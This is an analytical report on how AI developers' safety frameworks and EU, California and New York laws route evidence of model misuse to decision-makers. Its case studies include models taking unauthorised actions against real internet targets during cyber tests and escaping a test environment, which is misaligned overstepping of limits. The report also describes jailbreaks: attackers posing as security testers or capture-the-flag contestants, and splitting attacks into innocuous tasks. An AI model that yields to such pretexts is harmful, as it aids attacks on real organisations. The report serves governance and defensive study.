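- real-time monitoring and automatic alerts;
- public comments on X, the social media platform;
- employees who escalate a concern;
- users, developers who build on its models, and other outsiders.

xAI added the last two in June. In 2025, it had warned that reports from outsiders were less useful for AI models than for social media, because most people use AI in private. That was a good point, and it also applies to watching comments on X. The public can see an offensive image that Grok, xAI's model, posts there, but not a private conversation about a pathogen. For the most dangerous misuse, the risk owner therefore depends mainly on xAI's own monitoring.

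xAI also invites the public to report problems. On its *Trust & Safety* page, the company says it takes every report seriously, but it doesn't say there who receives reports or what happens next.

### What xAI must do about an incident

Under the 2025 versions, xAI listed four steps that it "may" take on learning of an imminent threat of serious harm:

1. notify law enforcement, if it considers this warranted;
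2. revoke the access of the accounts involved;
3. temporarily shut down the system;
4. examine afterward what went wrong, and perhaps change its practices.

Because every step was optional, xAI could conclude that keeping a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophe and still keep it running without violating the framework.

The June version commits xAI more firmly to the first steps of the process. xAI "will investigate" the causes and effects of critical incidents and imminent threats and, if necessary, act to contain them. Revoking access, shutting down the system and reviewing the event afterward remain optional. The June version also replaces the general option to notify law enforcement with a promise to give the authorities a copy of xAI's incident report when the law requires the incident to be reported.

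xAI does not require anyone to reassess a model's risks after a misuse finding. It says it "may" run smaller evaluations at certain points, including after a serious incident or when it has reason to believe that its basis for accepting a risk has materially changed. It could therefore decline to evaluate a model even after concluding that its original reasons for releasing it no longer held. In the December 2025 text, xAI promised to update the framework itself "in response to incidents", but in the June text it promises only periodic review.

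Misuse evidence is more likely to be considered in the scheduled assessment. xAI must fully assess its frontier models at least once a year, and post-market monitoring is one of the five inputs to its analysis of each risk. The stated purpose of that monitoring is to help determine whether a risk could be unacceptable. This links monitoring to risk acceptance more closely than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. But xAI's examples of monitoring are user feedback, incident forms, malware, software repositories and public forums, and it doesn't mention its own account investigations. It also doesn't say who decides whether the risk is acceptable.

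The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade in July, partly because no procedure connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to its decisions about deployment. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the new framework, in which xAI says it will proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. That answers the criticism on paper, but the same revision removed the 2025 versions' requirement that models answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That figure would have helped anyone check xAI's judgment, and a risk owner could have compared it with what happened in actual use.

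If Grok were the model in the pathogen case, the relevant risk owner would be responsible for watching for such an event, and xAI would have to investigate the event if it counted as a critical incident. xAI could then ban the users and do nothing more until the annual assessment, which might be eleven months away.

| Clause | Who must send? | What must they send? | Who must receive it? | When? | What must the recipient do? |
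|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: residual-risk analysis | No one in particular | Reported incidents from other relevant models | Whichever officer decides on the model | Before deployment | Approve the model or ask for more |
| Meta: report update | No one in particular | Unstated | No one expressly, though the Director is responsible for the report | "Promptly" after a material change | See that Meta updates the report |
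| Meta: staff reports of danger (planned) | No one must file one, but Meta must pass it on | The employee's report | Both officers and the governance function | "Ultimately" | Nothing specific |
| xAI: monitoring for incidents | No one | Nothing, since the owner must look for it | The risk owner | Continuously, it seems | xAI must investigate critical incidents and may act |
| xAI: full assessment | No one in particular | Results of post-market monitoring | No one in particular | At least once a year | Someone must assess the risks |
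| xAI: evaluation after an incident | No one | Nothing | No one | If xAI chooses | Nothing |

### One person or a committee

A named person can be a clearer recipient than a committee. An investigator who must inform the Director of Alignment and Risk knows whom to contact, and the Director can't assume that a colleague has dealt with the matter. A finding sent to a committee can miss the agenda or reach only some members.

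This advantage depends on a rule requiring people to inform the named person. Meta has appointed its officers and made them responsible for most of the process, but the staff who see misuse first have no general instruction to report it to them.

xAI approaches the problem from the other side by requiring the risk owner to look for trouble. An owner with that duty can't easily excuse a failure by saying that nobody mentioned the problem. But the duty works only if the owner can see the investigators' files, which xAI does not promise. It also covers only critical incidents and imminent threats. Twenty minor jailbreaks might together show that a safeguard was failing, even though none of them was critical.

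The best argument for this lighter design is speed. If a model is helping someone build a weapon, the company should cut off access within minutes, and a person with both the evidence and the authority can do that without waiting for colleagues to meet. A single decision-maker is also easier to hold to account, because Meta's Board would know whom to question after a bad decision, while members of a committee could blame each other.

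xAI's text supports only part of this argument, because it gives risk owners responsibility without any stated authority. "We" may shut down a system, and the risk owner may or may not be the person who can order it. Meta's officers clearly have authority, but the Chief AI Officer also leads the company's effort to build and release better models. That gives Wang a reason to read worrying evidence generously. A risk owner who designed a safeguard has a similar reason to see its failure as minor. Committees have biases too, but they can include people with less at stake.

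The main objection is that outsiders cannot tell whether these individuals received any evidence. Meta's preparedness reports offer some indication, since a reader can check whether an update followed a publicly known incident. xAI promises to document its assessments but not to publish them, and its model card for Grok 4.6 consists of chapters on test results, with none on how people had misused earlier models. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit over sexual images produced by Grok alleges that staff warnings went unheeded. Neither company's framework requires a log of warnings that could help settle such a dispute.

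Outsiders can't see into OpenAI's or Google's committees either, but OpenAI promises to keep a record of the reports its advisory group receives, so an auditor would know what to request. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Meta set up audits of its framework, and those audits would be much more informative if Meta also recorded what its officers had been told. Keeping such a record need not delay the response to a serious case. Investigators could message the responsible person on the day they confirm the case, and that person could cut off access first and write down the reasons afterward.

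## Duties that come from law

California requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and New York will from 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice requires companies to consider evidence from a model's use when they judge whether its risks are acceptable. None of these rules requires a specific internal body to consider misuse data. Their requirements for reporting to the authorities are much more specific, with deadlines as short as 24 hours.

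### How misuse evidence enters the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, gives these providers one way to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, but regulators will assume that a provider following it meets the matching requirements of the Act, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers severe risks.

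Under that chapter, a company must monitor each model from its release until its retirement. This monitoring must gather information on whether the model's risks might no longer be acceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update. The company must take eleven example methods into account, such as bug bounties, user feedback and searches of known malware. Another is collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow, which is the kind of information a misuse investigator records.

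Under the code, a company deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable must take into account "at least" the information from its risk analysis, which includes the monitoring. If the risks are unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, assess the model again and, as necessary, restrict or withdraw it. The code therefore creates a duty to consider post-deployment information, but the duty falls on "Signatories", so it has the same weakness as the companies' promises about what "we" will do.

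A company must make this determination before release and again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The examples of such grounds include:

- a condition that the company said would invalidate its reasoning has come about;
- people are using the model in materially different ways;
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.

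A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The pathogen case from earlier sections was a near miss, since nobody was harmed. The company would still have to judge whether the case materially undermined its reasoning. If it did, the company would have to send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, an updated Model Report based on a new full assessment. None of the five companies' frameworks guarantees such a report.

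The code requires this update within "a reasonable amount of time". Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with the exceptions that OpenAI repeats in its Frontier Governance Framework.

The drafters used "appropriate" as freely as the companies do, but they defined it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The AI Office can use that definition as a standard for disputing a company's judgment.

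### Four responsibilities inside the company

The code requires companies to allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk. It also describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or to an independent council.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives who run activities such as research and product development. They manage the risks and the response to serious incidents.
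- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the overseers whether the company's risk management is adequate.

Separating the risk owner from the monitor addresses the conflict of interest at Meta, where the Chief AI Officer both leads model development and approves models. He could own the risks, but a different executive would have to monitor how the company manages them.

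None of the four descriptions includes receiving misuse findings or deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. Ownership comes closest because the owner has to manage serious incidents. The code also requires companies to give people in these roles appropriate resources, including "access to information and knowledge". If a company refused a risk committee's request for the misuse files, the committee would have a strong complaint under this clause, but the clause does not require anyone to send the files unasked.

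The law firm Latham & Watkins warns in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the code's structures may conflict with companies' existing ideas of who is responsible for what. A company with an established safety committee would have to work out where the committee fits among the four roles. The AI Office could at least ask how the arrangement worked in a particular case, because companies must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and provide the information on request.

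### Deadlines for serious incidents

A company that follows the code must report a serious incident to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
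| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident. Indirect involvement counts, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the company can't wait for proof. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. If the company lacks some of this information, it must record the gap, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

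The company then updates an unresolved report at least every four weeks. Its final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. That report must analyze the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and describe related patterns from the company's monitoring.

An incident counts as "resolved" only once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Banning the attacker's account would therefore not be enough. Somebody has to examine what the incident implies about the model, although that person could be an engineer on the response team.

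### Who signed, and how enforcement stands

When the Commission listed the first signatories in August 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign any of it. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but must show in some other way that it does.

The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The fines are for breaking the Act, since the code is voluntary. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes.

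The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special obligations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after their AI agents had broken into outside organizations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office considered them insufficient.

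Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers those incidents because they happened during testing. That argument would not protect a company whose customers misused a released model, so the Office probably has a stronger legal basis for asking about misuse.

The Office has limited capacity to pursue the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. People who work with AI providers may help, because they can now report violations to the Office through a secure tool, as *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) announced.

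### California

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, regardless of capability. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, in the words of the statute, which Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) reproduces. The framework must describe the company's approach to a list of topics:

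- national and international standards;
- capability thresholds and measures to reduce risk;
- assessments by outsiders;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- the response to critical safety incidents;
- internal governance.

The company must also review the framework every year, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains.

The law lets each company decide what its descriptions contain. A framework could meet the governance requirement by naming a committee without requiring it to read anything. The law also requires a company to describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. OpenAI's launch reviews fit this topic well. No equivalent topic covers misuse that investigators discover after a launch, unless it amounts to a critical safety incident.

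The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four kinds of critical safety incident: harmful tampering with a model, a catastrophe, a harmful loss of control, and a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to an authority within 24 hours.

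Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. When a customer persuades a model to help with an attack, the relevant kind is usually catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The pathogen case would not qualify because nobody was hurt. An incident report also contains little that would help anyone reassess a model, since it only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened and whether the model was in internal use.

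Every three months, large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Preparing the summaries gives the company a regular occasion to review what its own staff's use has revealed, but the requirement does not cover what customers do.

The law's best internal route is its whistleblower protections. Large developers must give employees who manage the risk of critical incidents an anonymous way to report a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" arising from catastrophic risk. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Meta's planned protocol for staff reports also uses the phrase "specific and substantial danger". A misuse investigator could send a finding to senior leaders this way, but only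 if the danger seemed catastrophic and the investigator chose to report it.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 after Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's. The act also uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it excludes the same cases of misuse.

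New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A 24-hour deadline again applies to imminent danger. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will also receive quarterly summaries on internal use. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

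An early draft of New York's AI safety law would have required companies to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. California's framework rules, which New York has now copied, contain no such requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final act also omits the third-party audit requirements and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts.

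New York could still become stricter without new legislation. The department has broad authority to write rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It might require more informative incident reports, but it is less clear whether it could also tell a company which committee must read them.

### An attack that a regulator hears about first

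Suppose criminals get past the safeguards on an OpenAI model and use it to hack a European hospital group and steal patient records. If the breach is serious, OpenAI must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of establishing the model's involvement.

The Safety Advisory Group recommended releasing the model after finding its cyber safeguards sufficient, and the attack is evidence against that finding. Yet no rule sets a deadline for telling the group about the attack, and the published summary of OpenAI's incident plan does not mention the group. Officials in Brussels could therefore learn of the failure while the group remained unaware.

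The EU code requires OpenAI to reassess the model if the attack materially undermines the case for accepting its risks. But security staff and an executive could do this without the group, and they would have a "reasonable" time to do it. At Anthropic, the Risk Reports that the Responsible Scaling Officer approves exclude cyberattacks by users, so any duty to inform the officer would have to come from the company's separate compliance framework.

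In practice the gap is probably narrower, because few companies would notify a regulator of a serious breach without telling senior management. But the people who approve the notification decide whether the event meets a legal definition and what the company must disclose, and they can do both without considering whether the model should stay on sale.

The same attack would probably not be reportable in California or New York unless it caused a catastrophe. The regimes also seem to differ on the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. The state laws would require a report if a model used deceptive techniques against its developer, outside a test designed to elicit them, in a way that demonstrated materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met all these conditions, particularly the last. Bastians and Herbosch (2026)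 argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the EU's Act, and OpenAI did inform the AI Office.

Arnold and Llerena also object that a company may not know whether a model was deceptive until it investigates, although reporting is meant to bring out such information. Internal routes that depend on a "material" or "major" finding have a similar problem.

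### How a voluntary "will" gains legal force

Before SB 53, a company that wrote "the council will review every material update" and then skipped a review risked little more than criticism. Under the California law, a company chooses what to promise in its published framework but must then comply with it. If it does not, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists such noncompliance among the grounds for a penalty.

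What California law requires of Google DeepMind depends on the wording of the company's own framework. Google appears to have no separate framework for California, so failing to submit a materially revised safety case for review would probably break the law. Ignoring a misuse finding would not, because the framework says only that staff "may" revise the safety case in response to monitoring.

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary framework separate from the one the law requires. The legal duty to comply applies to the required framework, so a promise in the voluntary one may not be enforceable in the same way. This matters for the Safety Advisory Group, whose rules are mostly in OpenAI's voluntary document. The law also prohibits false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which might cover a promise that the company had quietly stopped keeping.

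### Does the law encourage companies to write "may"?

There is a plausible argument that enforcement weakens the promises it is supposed to protect:

1. A company can incur a penalty for breaking a promise in its framework.
2. It incurs none for omitting the promise, as long as the framework covers the required topics.
3. A lawyer reviewing the draft therefore has a reason to replace "will" with "may" wherever staff might one day fail to deliver.
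4. So frameworks will tend to promise less than they would have without the law.

Arnold and Llerena identify a similar incentive in reporting rules. If a company has to report only when it conducts a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company gains by doing fewer or less rigorous ones. They propose setting minimum requirements. For frameworks, that would mean specifying some duties that every company must accept, so that a cautious lawyer could not remove them.

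One reply is that a million-dollar penalty is too small to influence these companies much, though a public finding that a developer had broken its own safety rules would hurt it more by damaging its reputation. The EU code also gives companies a reason to avoid "may". Its signatories have accepted a text that uses "will" throughout, and they must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, so a conspicuous "may" could attract questions. Some companies that switch to "may" never intended to do more, and for them the weaker wording is at least accurate.

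The revisions so far don't clearly show how the law has affected companies' frameworks. Google DeepMind weakened its duty to update safety cases in September 2025, the month California enacted SB 53 but before the law applied. The company's lawyers could have anticipated the law, but the change is poor evidence of the law's effect. xAI's June 2026 revision removed the phrase "may utilize", but it also removed the numerical limit on answers to dangerous questions. Meta's April 2026 framework contains a firm duty to update its risk reports.

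OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework fits the argument better. The EU code says that companies "will update" a Model Report when something has materially undermined the case for accepting a model's risks, and OpenAI's framework adds "as appropriate" to this promise. If those words are used as the code defines them, they change little, but in their ordinary sense they let the company decide that no update is needed. A lawyer worried about penalties would add such a phrase, although a drafter might also add it out of habit.

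OpenAI's planned replacement for the Preparedness Framework should provide better evidence, because the company is writing it with California's penalties and the EU's enforcement powers already in force. The clauses on the Safety Advisory Group will be the most informative, because the current version still uses "will" in several places where a cautious lawyer might want softer wording.

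## What four misuse cases show about the routes

When companies disclose a misuse case, they usually explain how they found it and what they did about the accounts involved, but say much less about who else in the company heard about it. In the four cases here, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, none of the companies said in its main public statement that its governance body had considered the finding. The governance bodies may still have heard about the cases, since companies rarely publish their internal discussions. All four cases led to changes in safeguards or enforcement rules, so the information did reach people who could act on it.

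### Anthropic and the espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into the computer systems of about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

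The attackers got around Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defenses. They also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity went on for so long. The case showed that a safeguard can miss an attack spread over thousands of requests if it judges each request separately.

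Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, part of its Safeguards organization, investigated for ten days. The company banned accounts as it found them and notified victims and the authorities. Afterward it improved its cyber classifiers and began work on a system to detect autonomous attacks early. It also said the case had informed its "cyber harm policy frameworks", but did not say which documents these were or who was responsible for them.

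Anthropic did not mention the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust in this account. The chief executive, who approves Risk Reports together with the officer, was very likely told before the company accused a foreign state of espionage. But that is an inference, and approving a public statement is different from reconsidering a model's risks.

Anthropic's next opportunity to do that came in February 2026, three months after the disclosure, when it adopted a new Responsible Scaling Policy and published its first Risk Report under it. Neither document listed cyberattacks by users as a priority threat. In an appendix to the Risk Report, Anthropic explained that its Threat Intelligence research helps it develop cyber defenses, while the policy focuses on a few risks with both high potential damage and high likelihood. The policy gives lower priority to attacks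 that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are "specific reasons to expect AI to change historical patterns".

The espionage campaign looks like such a reason. Anthropic had called it the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention, and concluded that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had fallen substantially. Elsewhere in the same Risk Report, it listed cyberattacks among the "catastrophic harm categories" that its usage policy prohibits. But it did not apply its criteria to cyberattacks in the appendix, so readers can't tell whether anyone weighed the campaign when choosing the four threats. Anthropic could still argue that a handful of break-ins is far from a catastrophe.

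The investigators did revise their view of what makes an attacker dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) compared the behavior of users behind 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over the previous year with a standard catalog of hacking techniques. In a related post, Anthropic discussed the espionage campaign as an example and concluded that the best sign of a high-risk attacker was the software built around the model, especially software that let the model link the stages of an attack with little human input. Anthropic updated its classifiers in response to the study. The revised view was a change to a threat model in the ordinary sense, and Anthropic recorded it in research posts outside the Risk Reports.

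Later evidence suggests the campaign was an early example of a trend. In most of the operations in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) for September, attackers used AI to carry out or coordinate the attack directly, not just to answer questions.

Anthropic's system cards, which it publishes with new models, cover cyber abilities, but the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists cyber tests separately from the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). Such tests can still affect a release. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release after tests showed a leap in its ability to attack computer systems. The company later offered the same model as Fable 5, with broader classifiers. So Anthropic can respond to cyber risk without a formal category for it, although the known reason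 for holding this model back was test results, not misuse.

The August Risk Report still had no chapter, rating or threshold for cyberattacks by users. It did say that Anthropic was moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because attacks spread over many requests are hard to see in any single one. This change closely matches the lesson of the espionage campaign. Anthropic said it had caught several attacks that used compromised customer accounts only by looking across many requests. The change's inclusion in the report is good evidence that some findings about cyber misuse reach the officer who approves these reports. The blog post does not connect the change to the espionage campaign, and other cases may have prompted it.

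Evidence about misbehaving models had a clearer effect. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. These results were the main reason Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, even though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the old one. It then repeated the new rating in its system card for Fable 5.1, attributing the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

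The tests ended on 28 July and the Risk Report appeared on 14 August, so evidence changed a formal rating in less than three weeks. The espionage campaign could not have changed a rating, because Anthropic has one for attacks that a model makes on its own initiative but none for attacks that a customer orders.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025, and OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account. The company's vice president of global policy told Canadian ministers that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to inform the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI decided not to inform them.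 The Royal Canadian Mounted Police later confirmed that the company contacted them after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*).

The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Secondhand accounts of its story differ on who made the decision. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) suggests that the employees decided not to alert the authorities, while The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management. A lawsuit British Columbia filed in September makes the stronger claim, not yet tested in court, that the review team recommended a referral and company leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

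The disagreement matters because the accounts imply different faults. If the reviewers decided on their own, the finding may never have reached anyone senior. If leadership overruled them, the finding did reach senior people, and the problem was their decision or the rule behind it. The Safety Advisory Group does not appear in any of these accounts. Some of the leaders involved might also belong to the group, but deciding whether to call the police is a different task from reviewing a model's safeguards.

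OpenAI's explanation is that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, but the published versions of that threshold differ:

- O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".
- The Standard quotes OpenAI as requiring a "credible or imminent plan" for serious physical harm to others.
- Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's criticism of the company, quotes "an imminent and credible risk".

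A detailed plan with no date might satisfy the version with "or" but not the ones with "and". Someone who seemed dangerous but had described no plan could satisfy only the version about risk. The versions may all loosely describe one internal rule, but reviewers who applied them literally would reach different decisions.

OpenAI had reasons for setting a high bar for referring users to the police. Hundreds of millions of people use its products, often to discuss private matters, and violent fiction can resemble a threat. According to Edelson, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced.

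OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referrals. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases, and that a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer the case. She said OpenAI would refer the same account if the company discovered it today. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use to flag violence. O'Leary did not say who would perform those checks or receive the results.

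Some of these changes seem to predate the attack. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary described work on the criteria that had begun "several months" earlier. She did not say whether OpenAI had reviewed old cases under the new criteria. If the more flexible criteria were in place before February and nobody went back to the accounts banned under the old ones, the company missed a chance to reconsider this account. Companies could easily overlook this gap, because a case seems finished once the account is banned.

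The user also opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who do this, but the company found the second account only after the authorities had released the attacker's name. It then gave the account to the police and promised to improve the system.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that witnesses to the attack announced 30 new lawsuits in September, and that British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for them because it had left mediation. OpenAI has asked the court in California to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel reports that OpenAI refused to give the province the attacker's conversations. Without them, outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

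### Grave harm below a severity threshold

The harm from the Tumbler Ridge attack was far below the level that either of OpenAI's frameworks addresses, and neither has a category for chatbot users who discuss a shooting. A rule requiring investigators to send the Safety Advisory Group every finding about a tracked risk would therefore not have covered this account.

There are good reasons to keep such incidents away from a body that deals with catastrophes. Reviewers at a company with hundreds of millions of users must see many alarming conversations, and a senior committee could not discuss them all. Deciding whether to call the police takes speed and expertise in assessing threats, which a committee on model capabilities may not have. The case also provides little evidence about what the model can do, because people have planned shootings without AI. OpenAI's enforcement staff changed the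 referral criteria without any known help from the group.

However, the number of victims is a poor measure of what an incident reveals about a safeguard. A user banned by OpenAI returned without the company noticing, and OpenAI would use the same kind of ban against someone seeking help with a pathogen. If the group accepted a model's risks partly because the company bans dangerous users, evidence that bans are easy to evade is relevant to that judgment, whatever this user intended.

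This suggests separating how much harm occurred from how much the company relies on the safeguard that failed. A severity threshold tends to combine the two. An attack that kills eight people is a matter for the police and for the company's rules on violence, but the failed ban also matters to anyone estimating the risk from the model. Catastrophes are rare, so most of the evidence about whether a safeguard works will come from smaller cases. A committee that hears only about potential catastrophes will see very little of that evidence.

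The committee could learn most of what it needed to know about the safeguard from regular figures on how many banned users had returned and how long the company took to notice, without reading the conversations.

Thresholds based on a single incident also miss harm that accumulates across many incidents. Thousands of people can each suffer serious harm to their privacy or reputation without any one incident coming near the threshold. Grok caused this kind of harm in the winter of 2025–26.

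### xAI and the sexualized images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in revealing clothing. Most were women, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

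Grok posted many of the images in public replies, so victims, journalists and regulators could discover the misuse without a threat-intelligence team. xAI's staff may have noticed it earlier, but the company has not published a timeline of what they knew.

On 9 January 2026, X restricted Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced through its safety account that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. It did not name the person who made the decision. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, commented publicly on the controversy, so the company's top decision-maker knew of it. He said on 14 January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors produced by Grok.

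xAI's framework at the time made risk owners responsible for monitoring critical incidents, but xAI did not say that a risk owner had handled this one. The framework was designed for catastrophic risks, so there may have been no risk owner for sexual images at all. Musk once said that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety, according to thezvi. In such a company, an employee with a warning might reasonably wonder whose job it was to receive it.

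If New Mexico's allegation that staff warnings were ignored is true, the information reached someone, but xAI lacked a duty to respond. The allegation does not establish whether anyone warned a risk owner.

Regulators acted while xAI was still changing its restrictions. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general opened one on 14 January and demanded two days later that xAI stop creating and distributing the images. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The timing suggests that outside pressure helped bring about the restrictions, although xAI may already have been preparing some of them.

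These authorities relied mainly on laws about online content and sexual images. California did so even though its attorney general also enforces SB 53, which had taken effect on 1 January. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, so it offered little help with millions of smaller harms.

xAI has not published a risk assessment that it revised because of the episode, and it did not explain whether the events of January had influenced its June 2026 framework. The category of harmful manipulation that it added there does not obviously include sexual images.

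### Google and the imaginary competition

Google's Threat Intelligence Group tracks hackers who target or use the company's products. Its November 2025 report, *AI Threat Tracker*, described several cases of people misusing Gemini. In one, a hacker whom Google linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the hacker had already compromised. Gemini refused, so the hacker claimed to be competing in a capture-the-flag contest, in which participants practice attacking systems built for the purpose. Gemini then gave useful help, and the hacker kept using the same excuse while preparing real attacks.

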